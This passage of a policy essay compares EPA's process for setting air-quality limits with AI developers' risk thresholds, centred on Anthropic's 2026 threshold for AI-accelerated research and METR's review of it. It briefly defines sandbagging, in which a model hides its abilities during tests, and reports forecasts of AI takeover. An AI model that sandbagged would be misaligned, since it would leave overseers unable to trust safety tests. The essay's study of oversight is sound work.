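| Likely causal | Several high-quality studies, but some uncertainty remains | Years of breathing fine particles, and cancer |
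| Suggestive | Some studies find an association, but chance or bias could explain it | Fine particles, and low birth weight |
| Inadequate | Too little evidence, or evidence too weak, to tell either way | Years of breathing carbon monoxide, and lung disease |
| Not likely causal | Several adequate studies consistently find no effect at any level of exposure | Years of breathing carbon monoxide, and early death |

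The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this scheme in 2022 and judged the five grades scientifically defensible.

EPA's grades distinguish "inadequate" evidence, which means that nobody knows, from "not likely", which means that researchers have looked properly and found nothing. AI developers often use language that blurs this difference. Anthropic said in 2025 that it couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI used similar words about Astra in August 2026. A scientist could say "we can't rule it out" about evidence in any of EPA's grades except the lowest. The phrase may justify precautions, but it doesn't indicate whether the developer has strong evidence of danger or hardly any.

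The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would probably fall between "inadequate" and "suggestive" as evidence that AI helps novices. The experiment was careful, and most of the intermediate results favoured the group with AI, but too few people finished the tasks to settle the main question. The trial certainly wouldn't support a finding of "not likely". EPA warns against concluding that a pollutant is harmless from short experiments on fairly healthy volunteers, because sicker people with longer exposure may react differently. Similarly, attackers may be more skilled and more patient than the undergraduates in a trial.

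A grade describes how sure scientists are that a pollutant causes a harm, but a separate estimate is needed for how much harm it does. Anthropic makes the second kind of estimate in its periodic Risk Reports, which rate the danger from all its models together. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its rating for the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. To know how firmly Anthropic holds this view, readers also need a grade for the evidence.

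### Leaving out cost

EPA sets air quality standards without considering the cost of meeting them. The American Trucking Associations and other industry groups challenged this after the agency tightened its standards for ozone and fine particles in 1997. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Clean Air Act prohibits EPA from considering this cost when it sets a standard (summarised in WilmerHale, 2001). States can still consider cost when they choose how to meet the standard. EPA also publishes an estimate of costs and benefits, but can't use it to choose the level.

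Everyone therefore knows that the limit is supposed to reflect health alone, and anyone who thinks it costs too much can look up the estimated cost. Cost may still influence the decision without being acknowledged. Scientists haven't found a level of fine particles below which nobody is harmed, so a limit that removed all risk would be close to zero and would shut down much of the economy. The head of EPA has to set the limit somewhere above zero, and has a good legal reason never to give cost as the explanation.

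When an AI company sets a threshold, it can choose whether to count the downsides of a delayed release. Counting them is defensible, because customers are worse off when a useful model arrives late, but the company should say whether it counted them.

### Reconstructing one AI threshold

AI developers spread their reasoning across frameworks and system cards. Anthropic's Risk Reports go further than either. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) writes that he now thinks he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports at first. He credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

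This documentation doesn't necessarily explain why a threshold has the value it has. Anthropic's limit for the weapon-planning trial of Claude Opus 4 is a fair test case because it is numerical and Anthropic published the results with it. The company considered an uplift of 2.8× or less acceptable and thought that 5× or more would add significant risk. The table compares what an outsider can find out about this limit and about EPA's proposed health goal for perchlorate in drinking water.

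| | Perchlorate, 20 micrograms per litre | Planning trial, 2.8× |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | Loss of one IQ point in the children of iodine-deficient women | A catastrophe caused with a biological weapon |
| Data | About 3,600 mothers and their children | Two groups of eight to ten people, with average scores |
| Step from harm to number | A published two-step model | "Simple quantitative modeling", without the equation or the inputs |
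| Harm considered acceptable | One IQ point, with earlier figures for two and three | An "acceptable level" of risk, without a figure |
| Allowance for doubt | An uncertainty factor of 3 | None stated, though the gap between 2.8× and 5× may serve as one |
| Objections | Comments from the public, which EPA has to answer | None published with the system card |

An outsider can recalculate the uplift of 2.53× from the average scores but can't recalculate the 2.8× it was compared with. Some arithmetic on the two limits only makes them more puzzling. Suppose the added risk is proportional to the added chance of success. Then an uplift of 5× adds this many times as much risk as one of 2.8×:

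**(5 − 1) / (2.8 − 1) ≈ 2.2**

On that assumption, a significant risk is only about twice an acceptable one, although threefold errors in the inputs to such a calculation can change the answer by a factor of hundreds. Anthropic's model may have been steeper, with risk rising much faster than uplift, or the company may have chosen round figures that seemed sensible. Either could be reasonable, but a critic doesn't know which one to dispute.

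Anthropic may have had good reason to leave out some inputs, such as where it thinks attackers usually fail. But it could have published the level of risk it considered acceptable without helping anyone make a weapon.

### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which the research organisation SaferAI first released in December 2025, is the most detailed survey of what frameworks explain. Its researchers marked twelve companies from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Two researchers split the first round of marking, and two more checked the marks for consistency. A firm commitment earned a higher mark than a phrase like "we may consider". The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 marks,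 which makes the marks unusually easy to challenge.

Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. The Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will accept. Many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. One of the criteria accepts a qualitative answer, such as a description of a scenario the company will not tolerate, so the difficulty of putting a probability on a catastrophe does not fully explain the low scores. Meta comes closest to giving such a description in its threat scenarios, one of which describes a model that breaks into a company's fully patched network from start to finish without human help. Meta scored highest on modelling risk, with only 41 per cent.

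SaferAI isn't a neutral judge of what a framework should contain. It took its criteria from an earlier framework by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the assessment. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's policy, which came third. The choice of criteria also affects the scores. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, because it also counts things like published safety research. A high mark from SaferAI means that a company described a process in detail, but the process may still not work.

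The marks also still refer to Anthropic's policy of May 2025, although a revised version of the paper notes that Anthropic replaced it in February 2026. SaferAI left out system cards and other reports, reasoning that a framework is a lasting commitment while a system card may describe something a company did once. That is a sensible rule for judging promises, but it means the marks understate how much Anthropic now publishes.

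The researchers also complain that companies weaken commitments without explaining why. xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. The EPA would have had to explain such a change. Anthropic explains some of its changes in a dated log for its safety roadmap. In October 2026, for example, it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it was building more of its own.

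### Risks without a threshold

A company also decides which abilities get a threshold. Under rules it published in April 2025, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (meaning people couldn't already do the same harm without frontier AI), and "instantaneous or irremediable". Three areas qualified: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself.

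Five others became research categories, which OpenAI studies but hasn't given thresholds: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI thinks any of these could pose risks of severe harm. SaferAI's researchers point out that OpenAI doesn't explain which of the five criteria each one fails.

Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, since a threshold that nobody can test is little use. But this can exclude even a very serious risk if the science of measuring it is immature. Sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests, is a difficult case. A model that can do this makes every other test less reliable, and the better it is at sandbagging, the harder that ability is to measure.

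Cohere left out radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication because it found the studies of these risks "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". In EPA's terms, Cohere treated inadequate evidence almost as if it were evidence of no danger, though it did give a reason for the omissions. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10 per cent for explaining what they left out.

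OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in the same update and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. These measures may well work against customers who misuse ChatGPT, but none of them becomes stricter when a model gets more persuasive. The main purpose of a capability threshold is to make safeguards stricter as a capability increases. Google DeepMind has kept harmful manipulation in its framework, and the EU's code of practice requires signatories, including OpenAI, to define tiers for it.

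The fifth criterion excludes most gradual social harm. If people slowly stop checking what chatbots tell them, there is no sudden disaster, and OpenAI could in principle notice the trend and change its models. That is a reasonable argument for dealing with such harm outside a framework built for emergencies, but it depends on somebody measuring the trend and on people being willing to start checking again after years of relying on the product.

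Thresholds for individual models also leave out what several models can do together. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 lets users look for security flaws but blocks requests to write attacks that exploit them. An attacker could find a flaw with Fable, then write the attack with another company's model that is worse at finding flaws but doesn't block such requests. Both models might be below their developers' thresholds. Environmental law has a similar gap, because the EPA sets separate standards for six air pollutants although people breathe all of them at once.

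Pachocki worries most about abilities that nobody has thought to test. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a way to discover new kinds of risk. Epidemiologists can find a harm without first guessing how it happens, by comparing death rates in clean and dirty cities. AI developers can partly do the same before release by asking skilled people to explore a model without a list of dangers to look for. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hint at something like this, but none of them describes it as a search for new kinds of risk.

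Anthropic's August 2026 report is extensive but has a large gap. It analyses misalignment, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its core threat models don't include hacking by Anthropic's customers, although the abilities of Anthropic's models have been most visible in hacking this year.

### Withholding and saying so

Some of the reasons for a threshold should stay secret. If a company published exactly which step in making a pathogen its model had helped with, it would tell attackers where to use the model. Publishing a test can also make it unreliable for testing the next model. Companies have commercial secrets too, such as how they train their models.

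Anthropic gives two reasons for removing text from the public version of a 2026 risk report: the text would make misuse more likely, or it would expose commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. The second reason is harder to accept on trust, because the company is weighing the public's benefit against its own interests. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting others check the removals. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the removed text to METR and an internal review team, and asked both whether the removals were appropriate. METR has since read five passages withheld from the public version of another Anthropic report (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

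Health researchers have also been unable to publish data that supported a limit. A 1993 study of six US cities found that the death rate was 26 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. EPA relied heavily on the study for its 1997 air quality standard. Industry groups demanded the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so they gave the data to the Health Effects Institute instead. Both sides could accept the institute's findings because EPA and the motor industry fund it jointly and neither controls it. Its analysts largely confirmed the result in 2000.

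A company can nearly always disclose that it has withheld something, even when it can't disclose what. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists an appendix called "[Appendix redacted]". This is better than leaving it off the list, because readers know to ask about it, but they can't tell whether it concerns weapons or trade secrets. A company could usually also give the general subject, the length, the reason for withholding the material, and who outside the company has read it.

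Silent omissions are more damaging than stated ones because outsiders can't allow for them. Mowshowitz's good opinion of the August report depends on Anthropic not "silently omitting the worst of it". There is some evidence that it wasn't, because the company disclosed a failure that it would have left out if it wanted to look good. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons help hadn't been running on about 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic may still have other failures it hasn't disclosed, and only a reviewer with access to its internal records can find out.

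### A specimen statement of basis

A statement of basis for a single tier can fit on half a page. The example below is for an imaginary company, and all its evidence and numbers are invented.

| Field | Cyber Tier 2: breaks into a defended company network without human help |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of attempts that complete the whole attack. Ten test networks with up-to-date software and active defences, six attempts on each, up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Safeguards are required unless we show with 95% confidence that the true share is below 5%. |
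| Evidence | Two of four professional teams broke in, after about 30 hours. Our previous model failed all 60 attempts. Evidence that success on these networks predicts success against real companies: suggestive. |
| Judgement | We consider a 20% success rate dangerous, because a gang that tried ten times would get in about nine times out of ten. We did not consider the cost of delaying a release. |
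| Margin | Fourfold, from 20% to 5%. A factor of 2 for better tools that attackers may build after release, and 2 for differences between test networks and real ones. Both are our judgement. |
| Omissions | Industrial control systems, tricking employees, and several models working together. We have withheld two pages on the networks' software so that nobody can train a model on them. An outside reviewer has read them. |
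| Review date | 1 June 2027, or within 30 days of a successful test attack or a real attack of this kind. |

At the 5 per cent limit, a gang that tries ten times still gets in about 40 per cent of the time. A critic could ask why the company considers that acceptable when it considers nine times out of ten dangerous. The limit would have to be 1 per cent to reduce the gang's chance to about one in ten. To show that a model was below that limit, the company would need 299 attempts without a success, which could take up to 30 billion tokens. If the company objects that this is too expensive, then cost did affect the threshold, and the judgement field needs correcting.

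A statistician would probably object to the indicator. The company's 60 attempts cover only ten networks, and a model that fails once on a network may fail there every time for the same reason. If the result depends entirely on the network, the 60 attempts provide no more evidence than ten. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, which is above the level the company calls dangerous. In that case, the company would need to test more networks, because more attempts on the existing ten wouldn't help.

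## A threshold on the speed of AI research: Anthropic in 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns the pace of the company's own progress, so testing a single model cannot show whether it has been met. Anthropic meets the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough that the company makes two years of progress in one. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had done so.

The threshold is a response to the danger of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how a better model does more of the research, so the next one arrives sooner and does more still. Each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build another. Safety tests don't necessarily get faster when research does. If a test takes three months and the speed of progress has doubled, models will have made six months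 of progress at the old rate by the time the result is in.

### From an automated researcher to a doubled pace

In 2025 the threshold still depended partly on whether a model could do a particular job. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic would strengthen security if a model could fully automate the role of an entry-level researcher at the company, or if it accelerated scaling too much. Anthropic measured scaling in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Two years of growth at that rate, compressed into one, would increase effective compute roughly a thousandfold.

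Waiting for AI to take over a whole job is risky, because AI can speed up research a great deal before then. METR (2026) made this objection in May to Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also thought the company's staff survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had come out since the report.

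Anthropic reworded the threshold before its August 2026 Risk Report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the version in force since July, which has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

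The words "or expects" mean that Anthropic can meet the threshold on the basis of a forecast, before any finished model shows the progress. Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate makes the threshold harder to meet than comparing it with an average would. The second condition requires only a plausible link to AI, so the company can't stay below the threshold just by saying that the cause is uncertain.

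Anthropic also has an early warning threshold below this one. A warning about a rate needs to be set well below the main threshold, because the rate can rise quickly. For example, if the warning came when research was moving at 1.5 times the old pace, and that multiple then rose by 0.1 a month, the company would have five months to prepare. If it rose by 0.25 a month, the company would have two.

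### Measuring a change of pace

To estimate the pace of progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An analyst plots each model's value against its date, fits one line to the models before some break and another to those after it, and compares the slopes:

**speed-up = points gained per month after the break / points gained per month before it**

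Suppose a company's best model stood at 100 in March 2024, at 119 in October 2025 and at 143 in October 2026. The company gained 19 points in the first 19 months, or one a month, and then 24 points in 12 months, or two a month. It has doubled its pace. But this result is sensitive to small changes:

| Change to the example | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0× |
| The newest model's true value is 4 points lower | 1.7× |
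| The analyst puts the break in April 2025 | 1.7× |
| The fastest earlier pace was 1.25 points a month | 1.6× |

An error of four points is quite possible, since the interval around a single model on Epoch's public index can be wider than that. The choice of break is harder to defend, because an analyst who looks at the chart first will naturally put it where the line seems to bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more careful method, fitting several curves to the data, some straight and some bending upwards, and checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up.

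They attributed that speed-up to reasoning models. A new way of training models can therefore cause such a speed-up even if AI does none of the research, which is why Anthropic's threshold needs its second condition.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its data before the company sold shares to the public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers interviewed staff and saw figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and Anthropic's forecasts. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to models and free tokens.

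METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index alone, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

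METR's overall range is wider than the interval for the index, and METR gave several reasons for caution. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. This second reason is directly relevant to the threshold because Anthropic has to compare its current pace with the fastest sustained rate it achieved before.

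METR's figure for the speed-up is higher than the 1.7× in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been one jump, with the Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace. Outsiders can track a compute threshold or a public benchmark at least roughly, but here they would have lacked the most important data.

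Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to say when evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

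Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who is its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because a full explanation of the speed-up could help others achieve it. But it also means that Anthropic will want to publish less of the evidence for this threshold as that evidence improves.

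### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up. Rodriguez adds that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. This estimate is the least certain of METR's main figures, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

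An outsider can at least work out what such a share would imply. A speed-up of 2× means that Anthropic has added 1.0 to its old pace of 1.0. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the addition, it contributes 0.8, and the company would be going at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. So AI makes Anthropic 2.0 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be today. The same calculation for METR's whole range gives:

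| Pace compared with before | Pace without AI, if AI's share is 80% | Pace compared with having no AI today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.2× |
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.1× |

"Twice as fast" can therefore mean two things. On Cotra's reading of the policy, Anthropic compares its current progress with its past progress, and METR's central estimate meets the first condition exactly. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August Risk Report compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. By that measure, if AI still accounts for 80 per cent of the speedup, Anthropic would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to be working twice as fast as it would without AI. People could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a company had met a "2×" threshold.

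Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains than 2×. In informal polls in October, users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster to the same degree.

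Cotra thinks a figure near 10 is about right. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment, and was giving her own opinion. She reasons backwards from the doubling. Progress in capabilities comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, the algorithms' contribution must triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to double the total without speeding up compute. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She allows a range of 2 to 3 times.

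Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in this form:

**rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments)**

With the same compute, doubling discoveries takes four times the labour, and tripling them takes nine times. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She means that researchers would work as if they had ten days for every day that passes, which would help far more than hiring ten times as many people.

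Her estimate agrees well with the staff's own answers, but this doesn't prove much, because the square in her calculation comes from assuming that labour and compute matter equally, and she says the right figure could be substantially higher or lower. Other evidence supports a large gain but doesn't establish its size. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, applied several economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

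Researchers' output would thus have reached a 2× threshold long before overall progress did. Anthropic chose to measure overall progress because the speed at which models improve matters more directly for safety. The drawback is that this measure responds late. In the earlier example, suppose the company had kept to its old pace until April 2026 and then doubled it. By October it would have been going at 2× for six months, but its average over the previous 12 months would be only 1.5×.

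### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't believe the pace had doubled. It kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low". rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's reading of the document, describes the company as seeming less confident than before, partly because the models had reached top scores on its best task-based tests.

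METR reviewed that part of the report alongside its larger assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". If METR is right, the warning came too late to help much, because the main threshold was about three months away.

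Anthropic's own estimates rose in the meantime. Mowshowitz notes that its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5× or more. The company's statements then changed within days:

| Date in 2026 | Where Anthropic said it | What it said about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Risk Report | Research is significantly faster, but not twice as fast |
| Early November | Prospectus for its share sale | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
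| 9 November, when the model came out | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it |
| 10 November | Amended prospectus | It has met the threshold, on the basis of expected future models |

On 6 November, between the two versions of the prospectus, Cotra wrote that METR's findings seemed to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The last two rows can both be true, though they look contradictory. In the system card, Anthropic was judging one model, while the amended prospectus covered the company's overall progress, including models it hadn't yet finished. The policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects, so the model could be below the threshold even if Anthropic was sure the company would cross it.

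The two statements are still awkward for anyone who relies on system cards, because the card for Mythos 5.2 reported that the newest public model was below the threshold the day before the company declared the threshold met. A system card is a natural place to report what a model can do, such as whether it can help with a weapon. A company's rate of progress doesn't belong to any one model, so it needs a separate report, published on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish such a report within weeks, with its own analysis of its pace and of where it stands against its policy.

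### What followed from the declaration

Rodriguez writes that by the time Anthropic reached this threshold, it planned to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. Reaching the threshold didn't require the company to stop or slow down. Anthropic has also promised a framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027.

Anthropic took the larger steps voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described them on 30 November in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The company has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens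 already moved, and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay.

The declaration can't have prompted the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, about two weeks before it declared the threshold met. The company was presumably responding to the same evidence of faster progress, but because the delay came first, it doesn't show that the threshold worked.

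Anthropic has also adopted a rule on using AI to build more capable AI. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. This would give people time to study a new model before it helped to build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

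Anthropic finished its three unreleased models roughly six weeks apart. At that pace, a 14-day wait would keep each new model out of capabilities research for a third of its time as the newest one. With a 60-day wait, Anthropic would finish the next model before it could use the last one, so it would always be doing this research with a model at least one generation old. With a 90-day wait, it would be two generations behind. Research would continue with older models, which already help a great deal, so the rule would weaken the feedback without removing the speed-up that METR measured.

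### Critics of the pause and of the law

Some critics want much more than this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, gave a series of talks in a personal capacity after METR's report came out. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz also wants more time, though he thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case when it is only a real possibility. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the fear of a catastrophe within months as an outlier view even among people who worry about such risks.

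Anyone who takes Christiano's forecast seriously should find Anthropic's response too weak. The company has concluded that its rate of progress has doubled, which was the danger it wrote the threshold for, and its models will keep speeding up its research. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about this several times and isn't confident. As Amodei argues, six weeks is a long delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, but it applies to only one training run.

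Tech Trenches doubts whether outsiders can call the delay a pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. The company also decides when its security is good enough and what counts as capabilities research rather than safety research, so it can largely decide what the 14-day rule covers. The essay concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is credible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company used the time well.

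METR could check some of this, but only for as long as Anthropic gives it access. The company has said it will give six METR staff the same kind of access as employees. Mother Jones contrasts this with bank examiners, who meet much stricter standards of independence, and reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The assessment gives some evidence on both sides. METR published conclusions that were unwelcome just before a share sale, including that the August report understated the speed-up, but it left out most of its best evidence because Anthropic told it to.

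Other critics fear the proposed law more than the research. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. He also expects rules for frontier developers to favour companies that can afford large legal teams. He thinks these companies would help write the rules and then shut out newcomers.

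His first point is the stronger one. An agency that could extend a waiting period indefinitely would have great power over a few very valuable companies, and they would have strong reason to try to influence it. Congress could limit that power by setting a maximum extension and requiring the agency to publish its reasons. The second point applies less well to the waiting period, which would cover only developers that train frontier models. It would slow the leaders' use of their own newest models, which should make it easier for other companies to catch up. Mandatory audits and risk assessments, which Amodei also proposes, could well be harder on a small company than on Anthropic.

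In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to the measurement, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark and that real research is far messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that its models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released equally detailed figures.

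METR limited its estimate to well-specified tasks, so both findings can be right. A benchmark that always exaggerates progress by the same proportion wouldn't distort the speed-up, because the error would affect both slopes and cancel out. But Naam says the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. In the earlier example, if a quarter of the points gained since October 2025 reflected no real improvement, the true pace would be 1.5 points a month instead of 2, and the company would be well short of its threshold.

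## Revising thresholds as capabilities change

Anthropic reworded its threshold on the speed of AI research three times in 2026 before declaring in November that it had met the threshold. Companies have to revise their thresholds because the early ones were partly guesses and the models keep changing. But a company can use a revision to remove a limit that its next model would cross. US air quality regulation has the same problem, and the law gives EPA a timetable for revising limits and rules on how to do it.

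### The fine-particle limit since 2012

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review each air quality standard thoroughly every five years and allows earlier revisions. The EPA set the annual limit for fine particles at 12 micrograms per cubic metre in December 2012. It finished the next full review in December 2020, three years late, and did not change the limit.

*D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) describes how EPA later revised the limit. In 2021, under a new president, EPA identified newer studies that supported a stricter limit. Instead of starting another full review, it published a supplement to its 2019 scientific assessment, and in March 2024 it lowered the limit to 9.0 µg/m³. Industry groups and a coalition of states sued. After the next change of president, EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington in November 2025 to strike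 down its own rule. If the court had agreed, EPA could have dropped the limit without publishing a proposal and answering comments on it.

The court refused on 26 June 2026. It held that EPA must do a thorough review only for the five-yearly revisions, because requiring one for every revision would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science.

The limit of 9.0 is therefore in force, but it has had little practical effect so far because EPA hasn't decided which areas exceed it. A federal court in California has ordered the agency to do so by 6 February 2027 (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). States with areas over the limit will then have to plan how to clean them up. The delay postpones the limit's health benefits. EPA originally estimated that the tighter limit would prevent 4,500 premature deaths (Associated Press,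 *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot pollution*, 2026). The limit could also still be overturned, since industry groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court in August to review the appeals court's ruling (Lotshaw, *Industries, States Take Soot Rule Fight To Supreme Court*, 2026).

Shapiro and Burrus, in *Amicus Brief*, support the challengers and argue that EPA read a few recent studies selectively. A short review makes selective reading easier, whoever runs the agency. The law firm Bracewell (2026) notes that the ruling may also help the present EPA reopen the limit without a full review. If the agency wanted to return the limit to 12, it could do so the same way, but it would still need reasons that a court would accept.

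### How much changes between reviews

Fine particles are as harmful now as they were in 2012, so EPA mainly has to keep up with research. An AI company also has to keep up with its own models. Estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, for instance, run from about seven months, over the years 2019 to 2025, to about four months more recently. If a quantity doubles at a steady rate:

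**growth between reviews = 2^(months between reviews / months per doubling)**

| Time between reviews | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7× | 1.3× |
| 6 months | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| 1 year | 8× | 3.3× |
| 2 years | 64× | 11× |
| 5 years | 33,000× | 380× |

Five years is long enough for 15 doublings at the faster rate and between eight and nine at the slower one.

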